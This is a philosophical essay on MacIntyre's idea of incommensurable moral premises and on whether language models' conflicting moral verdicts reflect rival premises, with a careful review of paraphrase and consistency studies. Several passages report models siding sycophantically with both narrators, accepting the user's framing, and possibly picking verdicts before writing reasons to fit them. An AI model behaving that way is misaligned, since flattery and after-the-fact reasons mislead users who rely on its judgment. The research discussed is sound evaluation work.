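MacIntyre's account of how a dispute between traditions can end starts from ordinary life. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) describes a man who believes his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him, and another whose supposed friends vote to keep him out of their club. Each discovers that he has misread his situation. MacIntyre calls this an *epistemological crisis*. Hamlet, who comes home to find his father dead and his mother remarried, is another example.

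More information alone doesn't end such a crisis. According to a 2009 blog post on the essay, the person needs a new narrative that explains both how they could intelligibly have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs misled them so badly. The man who lost his job might realise that his manager praised everybody, and that he had mistaken politeness for esteem.

Traditions can go through the same thing. A tradition is in crisis when, by its own standards, it stops making progress on problems its members regard as important. To recover, they need new ideas that solve those problems, explain why the tradition could not solve them before, and keep enough of the old beliefs for it still to be the same tradition. Sometimes only a rival tradition can supply the solution and the explanation. Members of the tradition in crisis then have reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival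 is superior.

In the postscript to *After Virtue*, MacIntyre gives the example of Newton's physics, which solved problems on which its predecessors could make no progress by their own standards. He uses the history of science to argue against the historian Thomas Kuhn, who, as MacIntyre reads him, treated rival scientific frameworks as completely incommensurable.

A moral case would be slower and messier. Suppose the liberty side values private agreements because it believes adults are good judges of their own interests. After decades of unregulated medicine, its own economists find that patients can't judge the treatments they buy, and that published prices, ratings and second opinions don't help. If the equality side could explain these failures and the liberty side could not, defenders of liberty would have a reason to reconsider based on their own premises, without anyone ranking the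 two sets of premises from a neutral position.

So it may eventually be possible to decide between premises that are incommensurable now. Fuller, in *Incommensurability*, attributes to MacIntyre the view that incommensurability is real but that there are rational ways of overcoming it. However, the comparison takes a long time and applies to whole traditions with their histories, so it would not have helped the health minister who needed an answer about the clinics on Thursday.

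### The charge of relativism

Critics have called this position relativist. They argue that if every standard of good reasoning belongs to some tradition, then no tradition can offer outsiders a reason to prefer it, and each has as good a claim as any other. Perspectivists go further and hold, according to a review of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, that we cannot call rival traditions true or false at all.

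MacIntyre's main reply is that a tradition can fail by its own standards, and that if a rival can explain why, the two do not have equally good claims. He grants that rival traditions may each flourish for a long time without a serious crisis, and that neither can show itself superior during that time. His reply is enough to answer the claim that no dispute between traditions could ever have a rational outcome, but it does not guarantee such an outcome in a particular dispute, such as the one over private medicine.

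MacIntyre also argues that the relativist would need standards from outside every tradition to judge that all traditions have equal claims, and that there are no such standards. This argument is less persuasive, because a critic can reason from MacIntyre's premises without accepting them, to show what follows from them.

He replies to the perspectivist that people cannot adopt and drop traditions at will. Anyone who genuinely adopts a tradition accepts its account of what is true, and so rejects rival accounts that contradict it.

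Readers can accept these replies without sharing MacIntyre's view of which tradition wins. Lutz, in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions. MacIntyre’s Epistemological Stance*, separates MacIntyre's theory of how traditions compete from his allegiance to the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas.

### What the diagnosis predicts of a model

If a model's conflicting verdicts rest on incommensurable premises, its answers should show a particular pattern:

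- When the verdict changes, the moral premises change with it. An answer that abolition is permissible appeals to equal access, and an answer that it is impermissible appeals to freedom of contract.
- Each verdict follows from the premises given with it.
- When a prompt specifies one set of premises, the verdict stays the same apart from occasional random changes.
- When a user asks why equality should prevail over liberty, or the reverse, the model runs out of independent reasons. It restates the premise, or offers a defence that already assumes it.

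In an ordinary contradiction, by contrast, both answers would rest on equal access but reach opposite verdicts, or one answer would contain a step that doesn't follow. The last prediction is the hardest to interpret, because developers may have trained a model to favour one side, and the model could then rank the premises confidently without a neutral standard for doing so.

MacIntyre's theory is hard to apply even to a model that fits the pattern. On his account, moral concepts get their content from practices, the shared activities in which people learn what counts as doing something well. A nurse learns what fairness on a ward requires by working on one, with colleagues who will object if she gets it wrong. A model has learned from what nurses have written, but it isn't a member of any ward and has nothing at stake in its verdict.

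Prompts that name an ethical framework, such as "answer as a utilitarian", tell the model which family of premises to use. They don't supply the missing background, which in a tradition includes a history of disputes and its own standards for judging arguments. MacIntyre regards "utility" and "rights" as modern inventions, substitutes for an older morality. When a model moves between them, its reasoning resembles the arguments in chapter 2 of *After Virtue* more than the traditions in his later book.

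That resemblance raises a problem for the diagnosis. Olszynka notes that MacIntyre describes the average modern person's beliefs as deeply inconsistent. If so, Olszynka argues, debates may be irresolvable mainly because people cannot argue coherently, rather than because coherent principles clash. The same could be true of a model trained on what those people wrote.

The model also can't easily have an epistemological crisis. Hamlet remembers what he used to believe and has to account for it. Unless the software carries notes between conversations, a model that answers on Thursday has no record of the verdict it gave on Monday. If a user shows it both answers, it can write a plausible account of how it reached each one, but that account need not affect what it tells the next user.

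MacIntyre's closest human parallel to a language model is probably a person at home in two communities. *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post, retells his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who can live among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. This person must call the same town Doire Colmcille when speaking to the Irish and Londonderry when speaking to the English. For MacIntyre, each name carries a community's view of whose town it is. No third name is available that would leave the question open.

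Like the person in Ireland, a model is fluent in both vocabularies, but the person will eventually have to take a side, at least on whom to pay rent to. By MacIntyre's account of what adopting a tradition involves, a model that argues for equality one day and liberty another has adopted neither. The premises in its answers may be incommensurable even if the model holds none of them.

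## The view that the premises can be compared after all

Someone who knows both names of the Irish town knows that there is only one town. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued that people cannot disagree unless they agree about a great deal, which makes it harder to believe that two moral outlooks have no common measure. Other philosophers accept that equality and liberty are quite different values but hold that people can weigh them against each other in particular cases.

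### Disagreement rests on agreement

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues against the idea that two peoples might have concepts so different that neither could translate what the other said. He notes that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson says that different points of view make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, and that if there is one, they are not so incomparable.

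His argument against a complete failure of translation runs roughly as follows.

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that cannot be translated into each other.
2. A rival scheme would have to be largely true, or it would not be an acceptable scheme at all.
3. We have no grasp of what makes a foreign sentence true apart from translating it into a language we know.
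4. So we can make no sense of a scheme that is largely true but untranslatable.

Davidson uses a more everyday example for partial failures. A ketch sails past, and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) Your companion may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. If they have good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. We can interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of charity*. We can recognize differences of opinion or of concept only if we make that assumption, and he thinks there is no general principle for deciding which of the two we have found.

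Moral words work in the same way. If someone called it "impermissible" to feed a hungry child or keep a promise, and "permissible" to torture people for fun, we would suspect that they had swapped the meanings of the two words. We have no such reason to suspect the parties to the dispute over private medicine, who agree that illness is bad, that doctors can help and that some people can't afford to pay them.

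The American scholar of religion Jeffrey Stout turned this argument against MacIntyre in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). According to Quirk's *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Stout reasons that contending parties always have some common ground, so nobody can know in advance that a disagreement can't be resolved. In liberal societies the common ground includes platitudes such as "slavery is wrong" and a widely understood language of human rights. People who lack one of their opponents' concepts can borrow it. Stout calls this moral *bricolage*, from the French word for making things out of odds and ends. He compares the dispute over abortion with cosmologists' disagreement about the origin of the universe, because it isn't clear what will settle either, but neither seems impossible to settle rationally.

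Reviewing *Ethics after Babel* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Alan Donagan rejects that comparison. He argues that cosmologists agree on the relevant physics but lack observations, whereas both sides on abortion are confident of their principles and don't expect further medical information to help. The odds and ends available to them include contrary principles, so the whole collection cannot support any one answer. Stout could reply that a sensible bricoleur discards some of the pieces, but the parties to the dispute over private medicine disagree about which premise to drop.

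### Shared beliefs and the missing standard

In MacIntyre's debates, each party could state the other's argument well. But they lack a common basis for making progress towards agreement, as Chow summarises the point in *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre*. Davidson's argument shows that the parties share many beliefs, but not that any of these beliefs ranks equality against liberty, so it does little to rebut the diagnosis in *After Virtue*.

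Davidson's argument bears more closely on MacIntyre's later theory of traditions, which does involve limits on translation. *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (Cooper, 2015) follows the exchange. MacIntyre replied in 1985 that Davidson was attacking the idea that concepts organise raw experience, and that his own idea of a scheme did not depend on this. John Haldane then posed a dilemma. If speakers in a foreign tradition are recognisably talking about the same things as we are, their tradition isn't incommensurable with ours, and if we can't match their words to ours at all, we have no grounds for thinking the words mean anything. MacIntyre answered in 1994 that each language has its own standards of good translation, so a version that satisfies speakers of one may not satisfy speakers of the other. Cooper broadly sides with MacIntyre but objects that the two sets of standards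 must at least share basic logic, or nobody could recognise them as standards.

How much the parties to a moral dispute share beyond logic is partly a question of fact. Quirk accepts Davidson's argument but thinks Stout draws too strong a conclusion from it, because very general principles leave cases undecided. Two people may agree that one may not do evil to promote good, but disagree about whether killing people who passively support a tyranny is evil. They need a shared skill in applying the general principles or what Quirk calls *middle-level* agreement, which is agreement on principles about kinds of case, such as the principle that a military strategy of systematically harming noncombatants is unjust. He suspects that liberal societies discourage middle-level agreement by staying neutral about what a good life is, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

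Love of All Wisdom's 2018 blog post *How can traditions be commensurable* is more hopeful. It argues that many differences between traditions are not foundational, and that mid-level agreements can serve as common measures. Supporters and opponents of private medicine might agree, for different reasons, that an ambulance crew should not ask for a credit card. That agreement would settle much about emergency care, but it would not help settle whether a surgeon may sell a hip operation. Davidson's argument gives the parties reason to expect plenty of agreement, but not on the question they dispute.

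### Weighing different values

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, such as equality, liberty and knowledge, and that none of them is merely a form of another or a means to it. People compare such values all the time, even though it is hard to see what could rank things so different in kind, so MacIntyre's diagnosis does not follow from pluralism alone. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) gives the extreme example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody needs a common unit to make that choice. Similarly, most defenders of liberty would agree to close a private clinic if it left a whole city without surgeons, and most egalitarians would let it stay open if closing it shortened nobody's wait by a day.

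The best reply is that weighing the considerations changes the premises. The equality premises require the state to eliminate *any* offending institution, however little equality gains. Someone who weighs that gain against other considerations has replaced this requirement with a weaker one. That may be wise, but it doesn't show, by a standard the absolutist accepts, that the absolutist is wrong. People who weigh will also disagree with each other when neither consideration is trivial.

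Joseph Raz (1939–2022), an Israeli philosopher, held that two options in this range can be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In that case there is no ranking to discover, and reason permits either choice. The American philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many such options are comparable after all, by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. As Wang explains Chang's view, the values behind the two options are close, but there is no precise rate at which one can be traded for the other.

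Chang's main argument for comparability starts with two great artists, such as a composer and a painter, neither of whom is better than the other. We can imagine a series of painters, each slightly worse than the last, that runs from the great painter to a hopeless one. The composer is comparable with the hopeless painter because the composer is clearly better. No single small step seems enough to make comparable artists incomparable, so the composer and the great painter must be comparable too. The argument has a familiar weakness, because many small steps can together make a difference that no single step seems to make. For example, removing one grain never seems enough to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough of them does.

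### The small-improvement test

Raz and Chang both need to show that such options aren't equal. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe Patricia, who could become an artist, with creative freedom and no boss, or a banker, with financial security and foreign travel. Suppose neither life is better for her. Now add $1,000 to the artist's income.

1. The artist's life with the extra money is better than the artist's life without it.
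2. If the original two lives were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
3. So the improved artist's life would be better than the banker's.
4. But it isn't.
5. So the original lives were not equally good.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Each life gets a score out of ten for freedom and another for security. The artist gets 8 and 4, and the banker 4 and 8. The extra $1,000 raises the artist's security to 4.1.

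| Weight on freedom : security | Artist | Artist with $1,000 more | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.00 |
| 60 : 40 | 6.40 | 6.44 | 5.60 |
| 40 : 60 | 5.60 | 5.66 | 6.40 |

If 50:50 were the only reasonable weighting, the two lives would tie, and the extra money would make the artist's life better. But if Patricia may reasonably use any weighting from 60:40 to 40:60, the money improves the artist's life under all of them but makes it better than the banker's under only some. To be better under all of them, the artist's life would need a security score of about 5.4 instead of 4. Wang takes this account from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who call two options incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. A minority of philosophers reply that one life is better, or the two are equal, and that we can't tell which.

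The test concerns options, and it can give this result within a single set of premises. Suppose a health minister accepts the equality premises and no liberty premises, and can afford either to shorten waiting lists in the city or to open a clinic in a remote district. Both plans serve equal access. The minister may find neither plan better, and may still find neither better if the city plan is changed to treat ten more patients a year.

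Incommensurable options also do less to excuse a model's conflicting verdicts than incommensurable premises do. Suppose that abolishing private medicine and keeping it are incommensurable options. Then neither is better, and if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, abolition is permissible. A model that calls abolition impermissible on Thursday is therefore mistaken. Its answers would be easier to defend if it had only *recommended* abolition on Monday and retention on Thursday.

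### An argument that options are always comparable

Tarsney and colleagues argue that nothing is incomparable in Raz's sense. They consider two lotteries, each settled by one coin toss, that determine the lives of two people.

- In the first, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which is which.
- In the second, heads gives both people the improved artist's life, and tails makes both of them bankers.

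Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, which keeps the even chance of a banker's life but improves the artist's life they might get instead. What is better for everyone seems better overall. Yet if the two lives are incomparable, neither possible result of the second lottery is better than the first lottery's result, which is always one artist and one banker. It is odd for a lottery to be better when none of its possible results is better.

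A defender of incomparability has to give up one of these two thoughts. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that the second is the natural one to give up, and the numbers above show why this need not be a great loss. If we add the two people's scores and average over heads and tails, the first lottery comes to 12 under either of the uneven weightings, while the second comes to 12.04 under 60:40 and 12.06 under 40:60. Both weightings therefore favour the second lottery, even though heads is the better result under one and tails under the other. Someone who thinks of incomparability as disagreement among reasonable weightings can accept that, but it is harder to explain for someone who thinks there is no comparison to be made.

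### What survives every ranking of values

People who rank values differently may still have to agree about some arguments. The British computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon devised *value-based argumentation frameworks* to identify those arguments. A framework contains a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and the value each argument promotes. Different audiences rank these values differently. An attacking argument defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. An argument stands if standing arguments defeat every argument that defeats it.

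Here are three arguments about private clinics:

- *Legality* (liberty): private clinics should stay legal, because doctors and patients may make their own agreements.
- *Queue-jumping* (equality): private clinics let people who can pay get treatment first, which counts against keeping them legal.
- *Need* (equality): the state should make private clinics treat patients in order of need, and then nobody can pay to go first.

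Queue-jumping attacks Legality. Need attacks Queue-jumping, because it removes the unfairness. Legality attacks Need, because the duty would override people's agreements.

| Argument | Equality ranked first | Liberty ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | stands | stands |
| Queue-jumping | falls | stands |
| Need | stands | falls |

For an audience that ranks equality first, Legality's attack on Need fails, so Need stands and defeats Queue-jumping. Nothing then defeats Legality, so it stands too. For an audience that ranks liberty first, Queue-jumping's attack on Legality fails, so Legality stands and defeats Need. Nothing then defeats Queue-jumping, so it also stands, but it is too weak a complaint to close the clinics. In Bench-Capon's terms, Legality is *objectively acceptable*, because it stands under every ranking, and the other two are *subjectively acceptable*, because each stands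 under some ranking. The two audiences agree that the clinics may operate but disagree about the conditions.

If a model reasoned from these three arguments and changed its verdict on legality, a change in how it ranked the values could not explain the new verdict. But the method doesn't determine which ranking is right, and both sides must first accept the same arguments, attacks and labels. An egalitarian who thinks that selling medical care is unjust in itself would add a fourth argument against Legality. An audience that ranks equality first would then reject Legality.

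### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that AI systems designed as optimisers cannot detect when options are incommensurable. Such systems usually handle several objectives in one of two ways, and Wang illustrates both with a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. One rule in the study ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. This is *scalarised* optimisation, which combines the objectives into a single number, so any two patients are either ranked or tied. The other method, *Pareto* optimisation, discards an option if some alternative is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. The study used it to compare hundreds of possible rules by deaths, fairness between regions and other results, and left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

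Neither method picks out incommensurable options. A single score can produce ties, but they all pass the test for equality. The Pareto method keeps incommensurable options, but it also keeps equally good options and pairs in which one option is obviously preferable, as with the Holocaust and the cake. Wang suggests giving a system several scoring formulas with slightly different weights and having it report a hard choice when they disagree, much as the weightings did over Patricia. This is a concept he has not tested.

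Wang concedes that the argument may not apply directly to language models, because they predict text and don't optimise over real options. A good model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can write that the choice is hard and explain why, but he doubts that this amounts to recognising incommensurability. Of the studies he reviews, those that treat models as decision-makers either assume that every pair of options is ranked or tied, or look only at conflicts between values. An even split in a model's answers doesn't show that the model recognises incommensurability either, since uncertainty or a tie would also produce one.

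Training on human choices may not help much, because a booking for Lisbon looks the same whether the person preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after further thought. Wang's argument is strong against a system with one scoring formula. For language models, it shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated the ability, not that they lack it.

### Preference questions with no determined answer

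A simpler ability is to notice that the information given leaves a question open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested it on four models released in 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. (This is a different Wang.)

In one task the models saw one person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks apples first, then pears, plums and figs. Apples and pears together beat plums and figs, item for item. But the ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer apples and figs or pears and plums.

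When the ranking settled the matter, the models were right at least 85 per cent of the time, and usually every time. When it didn't, they said that it didn't in only 0 to 20 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the kind of ranking. They nearly always chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle held some 20 items, and rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Turning off the random sampling of tokens made no difference for the two models where the researchers could do so.

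These were not moral questions, and the gap was in the information about someone's preferences. With incommensurable options, the gap would remain even with complete information about the options. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about a confident verdict between equality and liberty, which might likewise come from an unstated rule that the model applied.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led to errors on questions that could be decided. In another task, the models had to work out from a list of pairwise comparisons whether one item ranked above another. With that option available, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from almost never recognising an open question to almost always doing so, but its accuracy on questions that the list did settle fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Letting models write and run their own programs didn't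 help with the bundles, because they built the same assumption into the code and got every open question wrong.

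## What tests that reword or reorder the question detect

Most consistency tests give a model the same moral case twice, changing something that shouldn't matter the second time, and check whether the verdict changes.

1. Ask the model for a verdict on a case, preferably several times, and take its most common answer as the baseline.
2. Rewrite the prompt without changing the case, by using other words, another narrator or another order of options.
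3. Ask for a verdict on the new version.
4. Repeat this for many cases and work out the *flip rate*, which is the share of cases where the change to the prompt changed the verdict.
5. Compare the flip rate with the noise floor, because some verdicts would have changed anyway.

Suppose a model changes 12 of 100 verdicts after the questions are reworded. If it also changes 10 when asked the identical questions again, the rewording had little effect. If it changes only one, the rewording explains most of the 12 changes.

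### Wording and uncertainty

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice, an early example of the method. The survey has 687 cases with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. Each case came in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders of the options.

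Suppose one model answers "refuse" to the mother's request half the time, whatever the form. Another always answers "refuse" in three of the forms and always answers "assist" in the other three. Across all six forms, both models split 50–50. Scherrer and colleagues tell them apart with two measures:

- *Uncertainty* is the average entropy of the answers within a form, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each answer. It is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.
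- *Consistency* is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each form and the answers to all forms together. It is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

Even on the obvious cases, three small OpenAI models were sure of their answers but changed them with the form of the question, while some small models from Google and the BigScience project were unsure in every form. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests models for transitivity, notes that human moral judgments also shift with order and wording.

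### Disputes from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was to blame. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view. The other six added a line meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four other models, all now well behind the newest, then either blamed the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or asked for more information.

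| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flip rates from surface edits are largely within the noise floor of 4 to 13 per cent, and that those from changes of point of view clearly exceed it. The conclusion about point of view is safe, but the one about surface edits is doubtful because the flip rate and the noise floor measure different things. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, while a flip is one new answer that differs from the majority of those three.

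If a model blames a post's narrator nine times in ten and the other party once, three runs will fail to agree 27 per cent of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only about 12 per cent of the time. With two possible verdicts, the flip rate from noise alone is between a third and two thirds of a noise floor measured by disagreement among three runs. The real test had five possible verdicts, so this is only a rough guide. For GPT-4.1, the corrected range is 1 to 3 per cent, well below the 7.3 per cent that surface edits produced. Only DeepSeek's rate of surface flips fits within its corrected range, so small edits probably have some effect on the other three models.

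Only about 58 per cent of the flips reversed the verdict on the narrator. In the rest, the verdict changed in some other way, such as from blaming the narrator alone to blaming both parties.

Changing the answer format also had large effects. When the models explained themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original posts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers normally put them, changed 22.5 per cent. Agreement between the three structured formats was 67.6 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but the averages for the four models in its appendix are 71 to 78 per cent. When the models saw only the post, with no instructions, 55 per cent of verdicts changed. That figure is less reliable because another model had to work out a verdict from free-form advice, a task on which two people agreed only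 66 per cent of the time.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied. But their sample for this part contained equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore overrepresents unstable cases, and its flip rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

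### Does a new narrator change the case?

Two conflicting verdicts contradict each other only if they concern the same case. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one of the surface edits deleted the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, where those details matter, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

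Changing the narrator is a harder case. Hare's principle that like cases get like verdicts implies that who tells the story makes no difference if everyone did the same things for the same reasons. But a model can judge only from the account it is given. "I asked her calmly" is somebody's account of their own behaviour, and a sensible reader might discount it. "The main person asked their partner calmly" reads like a neutral report. A model that gives more weight to the second sentence than the first can reach a different verdict from the same moral premises, because the evidence about the quarrel has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can alter how prominent a person's intentions are, which may be morally relevant.

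The change of narrator may not be the main cause of these flips. Third-person versions changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, but versions that stayed in the first person and only removed the references to Reddit changed 21.3 per cent. Both came with new instructions and labels, such as "At fault" in place of "You're the Asshole". The models may have been applying the forum's standards to the original posts and more general ones to the rewrites. If so, some flips reflect a change of premises caused by the new prompt.

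*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, with 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees and unpaid loans. Each dispute has an account from each party, based on the same facts. The model sees both accounts, and the researchers change only which party is "me" and which account comes first, so different evidence cannot explain a change in the verdict.

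Related tests present the same conflict as told by each party and count how often a model sides with both narrators. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that favouring both sides requires inconsistent moral judgments. This is true if the label that clears one party also blames the other, as "Not the Asshole" does on Reddit. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which runs this test on 1,591 pairs of posts, describes the result as telling both parties that they were "not at fault". Sometimes nobody is at fault, and a model that reaches that verdict has to clear both parties if the test offers only two labels.

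Changing the number of options can also change the question. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o rarely chose an action based on sanctity when given several options, but agreed with such actions fairly often when each was presented alone. They count this as inconsistency, but one can consistently approve of an action without ranking it first.

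### Paraphrase tests of newer models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in instant mode, where a model does little or no reasoning before it answers, and thinking mode, where it does more. Across both modes, the models gave the same verdict on 90 to 100 per cent of paraphrase pairs. Madur concludes that these models are much more robust to rewording than earlier research suggests.

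The test used only ten pairs, and no model changed its verdict on more than one of them in either mode. A model with a true flip rate of 7.5 per cent, the average for surface edits on the Reddit posts, would still change no verdicts in ten pairs 46 per cent of the time and exactly one 37 per cent of the time, so the result is compatible with no improvement on that rate. Thinking mode made no clear difference. Claude and DeepSeek went from ten consistent pairs to nine, and the other three models kept the same score.

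Larger tests give better evidence that paraphrase has little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about choices such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in four models' choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the values in clinical dilemmas. Flip rates stayed below 9 per cent and did not differ significantly from a noise floor of 3 per cent.

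The clinical test also included a control that reversed the patient's values, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B. Flips rose sharply. This shows that the models' answers depended on the content of the prompt, and that a flip can be the correct response to a new premise.

### Training for consistency

If a test counts only changed verdicts, a model can pass it without judging well. A model that called every act permissible would have a flip rate of zero. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) give a less extreme example in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, after a logic solver had checked that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical framework. It then compared them in pairs, and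 the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The model saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if its preference changed with the order.

On MoralChoice's ambiguous cases, reversing the options had changed 14.3 per cent of the verdicts before training. Afterwards it changed 6.6 per cent. Other measures did not improve with it:

- The model sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 44.0 per cent of everyday disputes, compared with 45.3 per cent before training.
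- It accepted the user's way of framing a situation more often, in 7.5 per cent of posts instead of 5.2.
- It picked the right moral for a fable out of five options 53.4 per cent of the time, down from 56.5.

The gain in consistency didn't carry over to another task either. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

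Putting four worked examples in the prompt also cut order flips, to 2.1 per cent, without any training. The rate of siding with both narrators fell to 26.8 per cent, but the model now accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of posts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a single small model and trained it only once in each configuration, so larger models may behave differently. Still, the results show that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee good judgment.

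### Four combinations of verdicts and premises

The flip rate depends only on whether two answers give the same verdict. The answers can also share moral premises or rest on rival ones, so there are four possible combinations of verdicts and premises.

| | Shared premises | Rival premises |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Both answers let the state abolish private medicine because everyone should have equal access to a doctor. There is no flip and no conflict to find. | Both answers let the state close a clinic that sells kidneys taken from patients without their consent. One objects that only the rich can buy them, the other that the patients never agreed. There is no flip, so the test misses the difference. |
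| Opposed verdicts | Both answers start from equal access, but one permits abolition and the other forbids it. The test records a flip, and at least one answer contains a mistake. | One answer permits abolition because of equal access, and the other forbids it because of freedom of contract. The test records a flip, although both arguments may be valid. |

The test gives the same result for both cells in the bottom row, so anyone who treats every flip as faulty reasoning will misdiagnose the flips that occur because the premises have changed. Noise makes the diagnosis harder because it can produce either kind of flip.

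One of the Reddit posts shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has changed its premise or only its reading of the narrator. Caffeine made the narrator's girlfriend anxious, so the narrator had questioned her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When a rewrite replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator, and DeepSeek's response cited a lack of respect for her autonomy. DeepSeek may have switched from a premise about preventing harm to one about autonomy. Or it may have applied the autonomy premise both times and treated the new sentence as a sign of arrogance.

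A rewording can also supply a premise directly. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that twelve models all chose compromises and other alternatives more often when the prompt asked them to consider ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict than when it was neutral.

Some evidence suggests that verdicts and reasons change together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) had nine models judge the same story while reasoning in different languages, and 19.3 per cent of verdicts flipped. Among the quarter of answer pairs with the most similar explanations, only 2.9 per cent flipped. A switch of premises would produce this pattern, but so would a model that chose its verdict first and then wrote reasons to suit it. The flips among pairs with the most similar explanations are better candidates for faulty reasoning, since the model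 gave much the same explanation for opposed verdicts.

Pairs of answers with the same verdict but rival premises matter because the premises can lead to different verdicts in a slightly different case. If the clinic's patients agree to sell their kidneys and get a fair price, the objection about consent disappears, but the objection that only the rich can buy kidneys remains. A model that switches between these premises would pass every paraphrase test on the first case but give conflicting verdicts on the second.

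Nobody knows how often models reach the same verdict from conflicting premises. Madur asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its verdict. Between instant and thinking modes, the named framework changed in 9 to 19 per cent of cases and the verdict in only 1 to 9 per cent, so models must sometimes have named a different framework for the same verdict. But the named framework also varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 cases when a model answered the same question three times in the same mode, so some of the changes between modes may be noise. The named framework also may not describe the model's reasoning, and two frameworks can support the same verdict through premises that don't conflict.

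One early test, *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), tried to compare reasons. It put five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions to eleven models. A language model then inferred a "rule of thumb" from each question and answer, and *SaGE* measured how similar in meaning the rules were. This could in principle catch a change of premises behind an unchanged verdict. But that model inferred each rule after the fact, and many rules fit any answer. In one example, a question about when to fight a losing battle gets the answer "It is never worth it", and the inferred rule is that cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win, though a rule against wasting lives would have fitted just as well.

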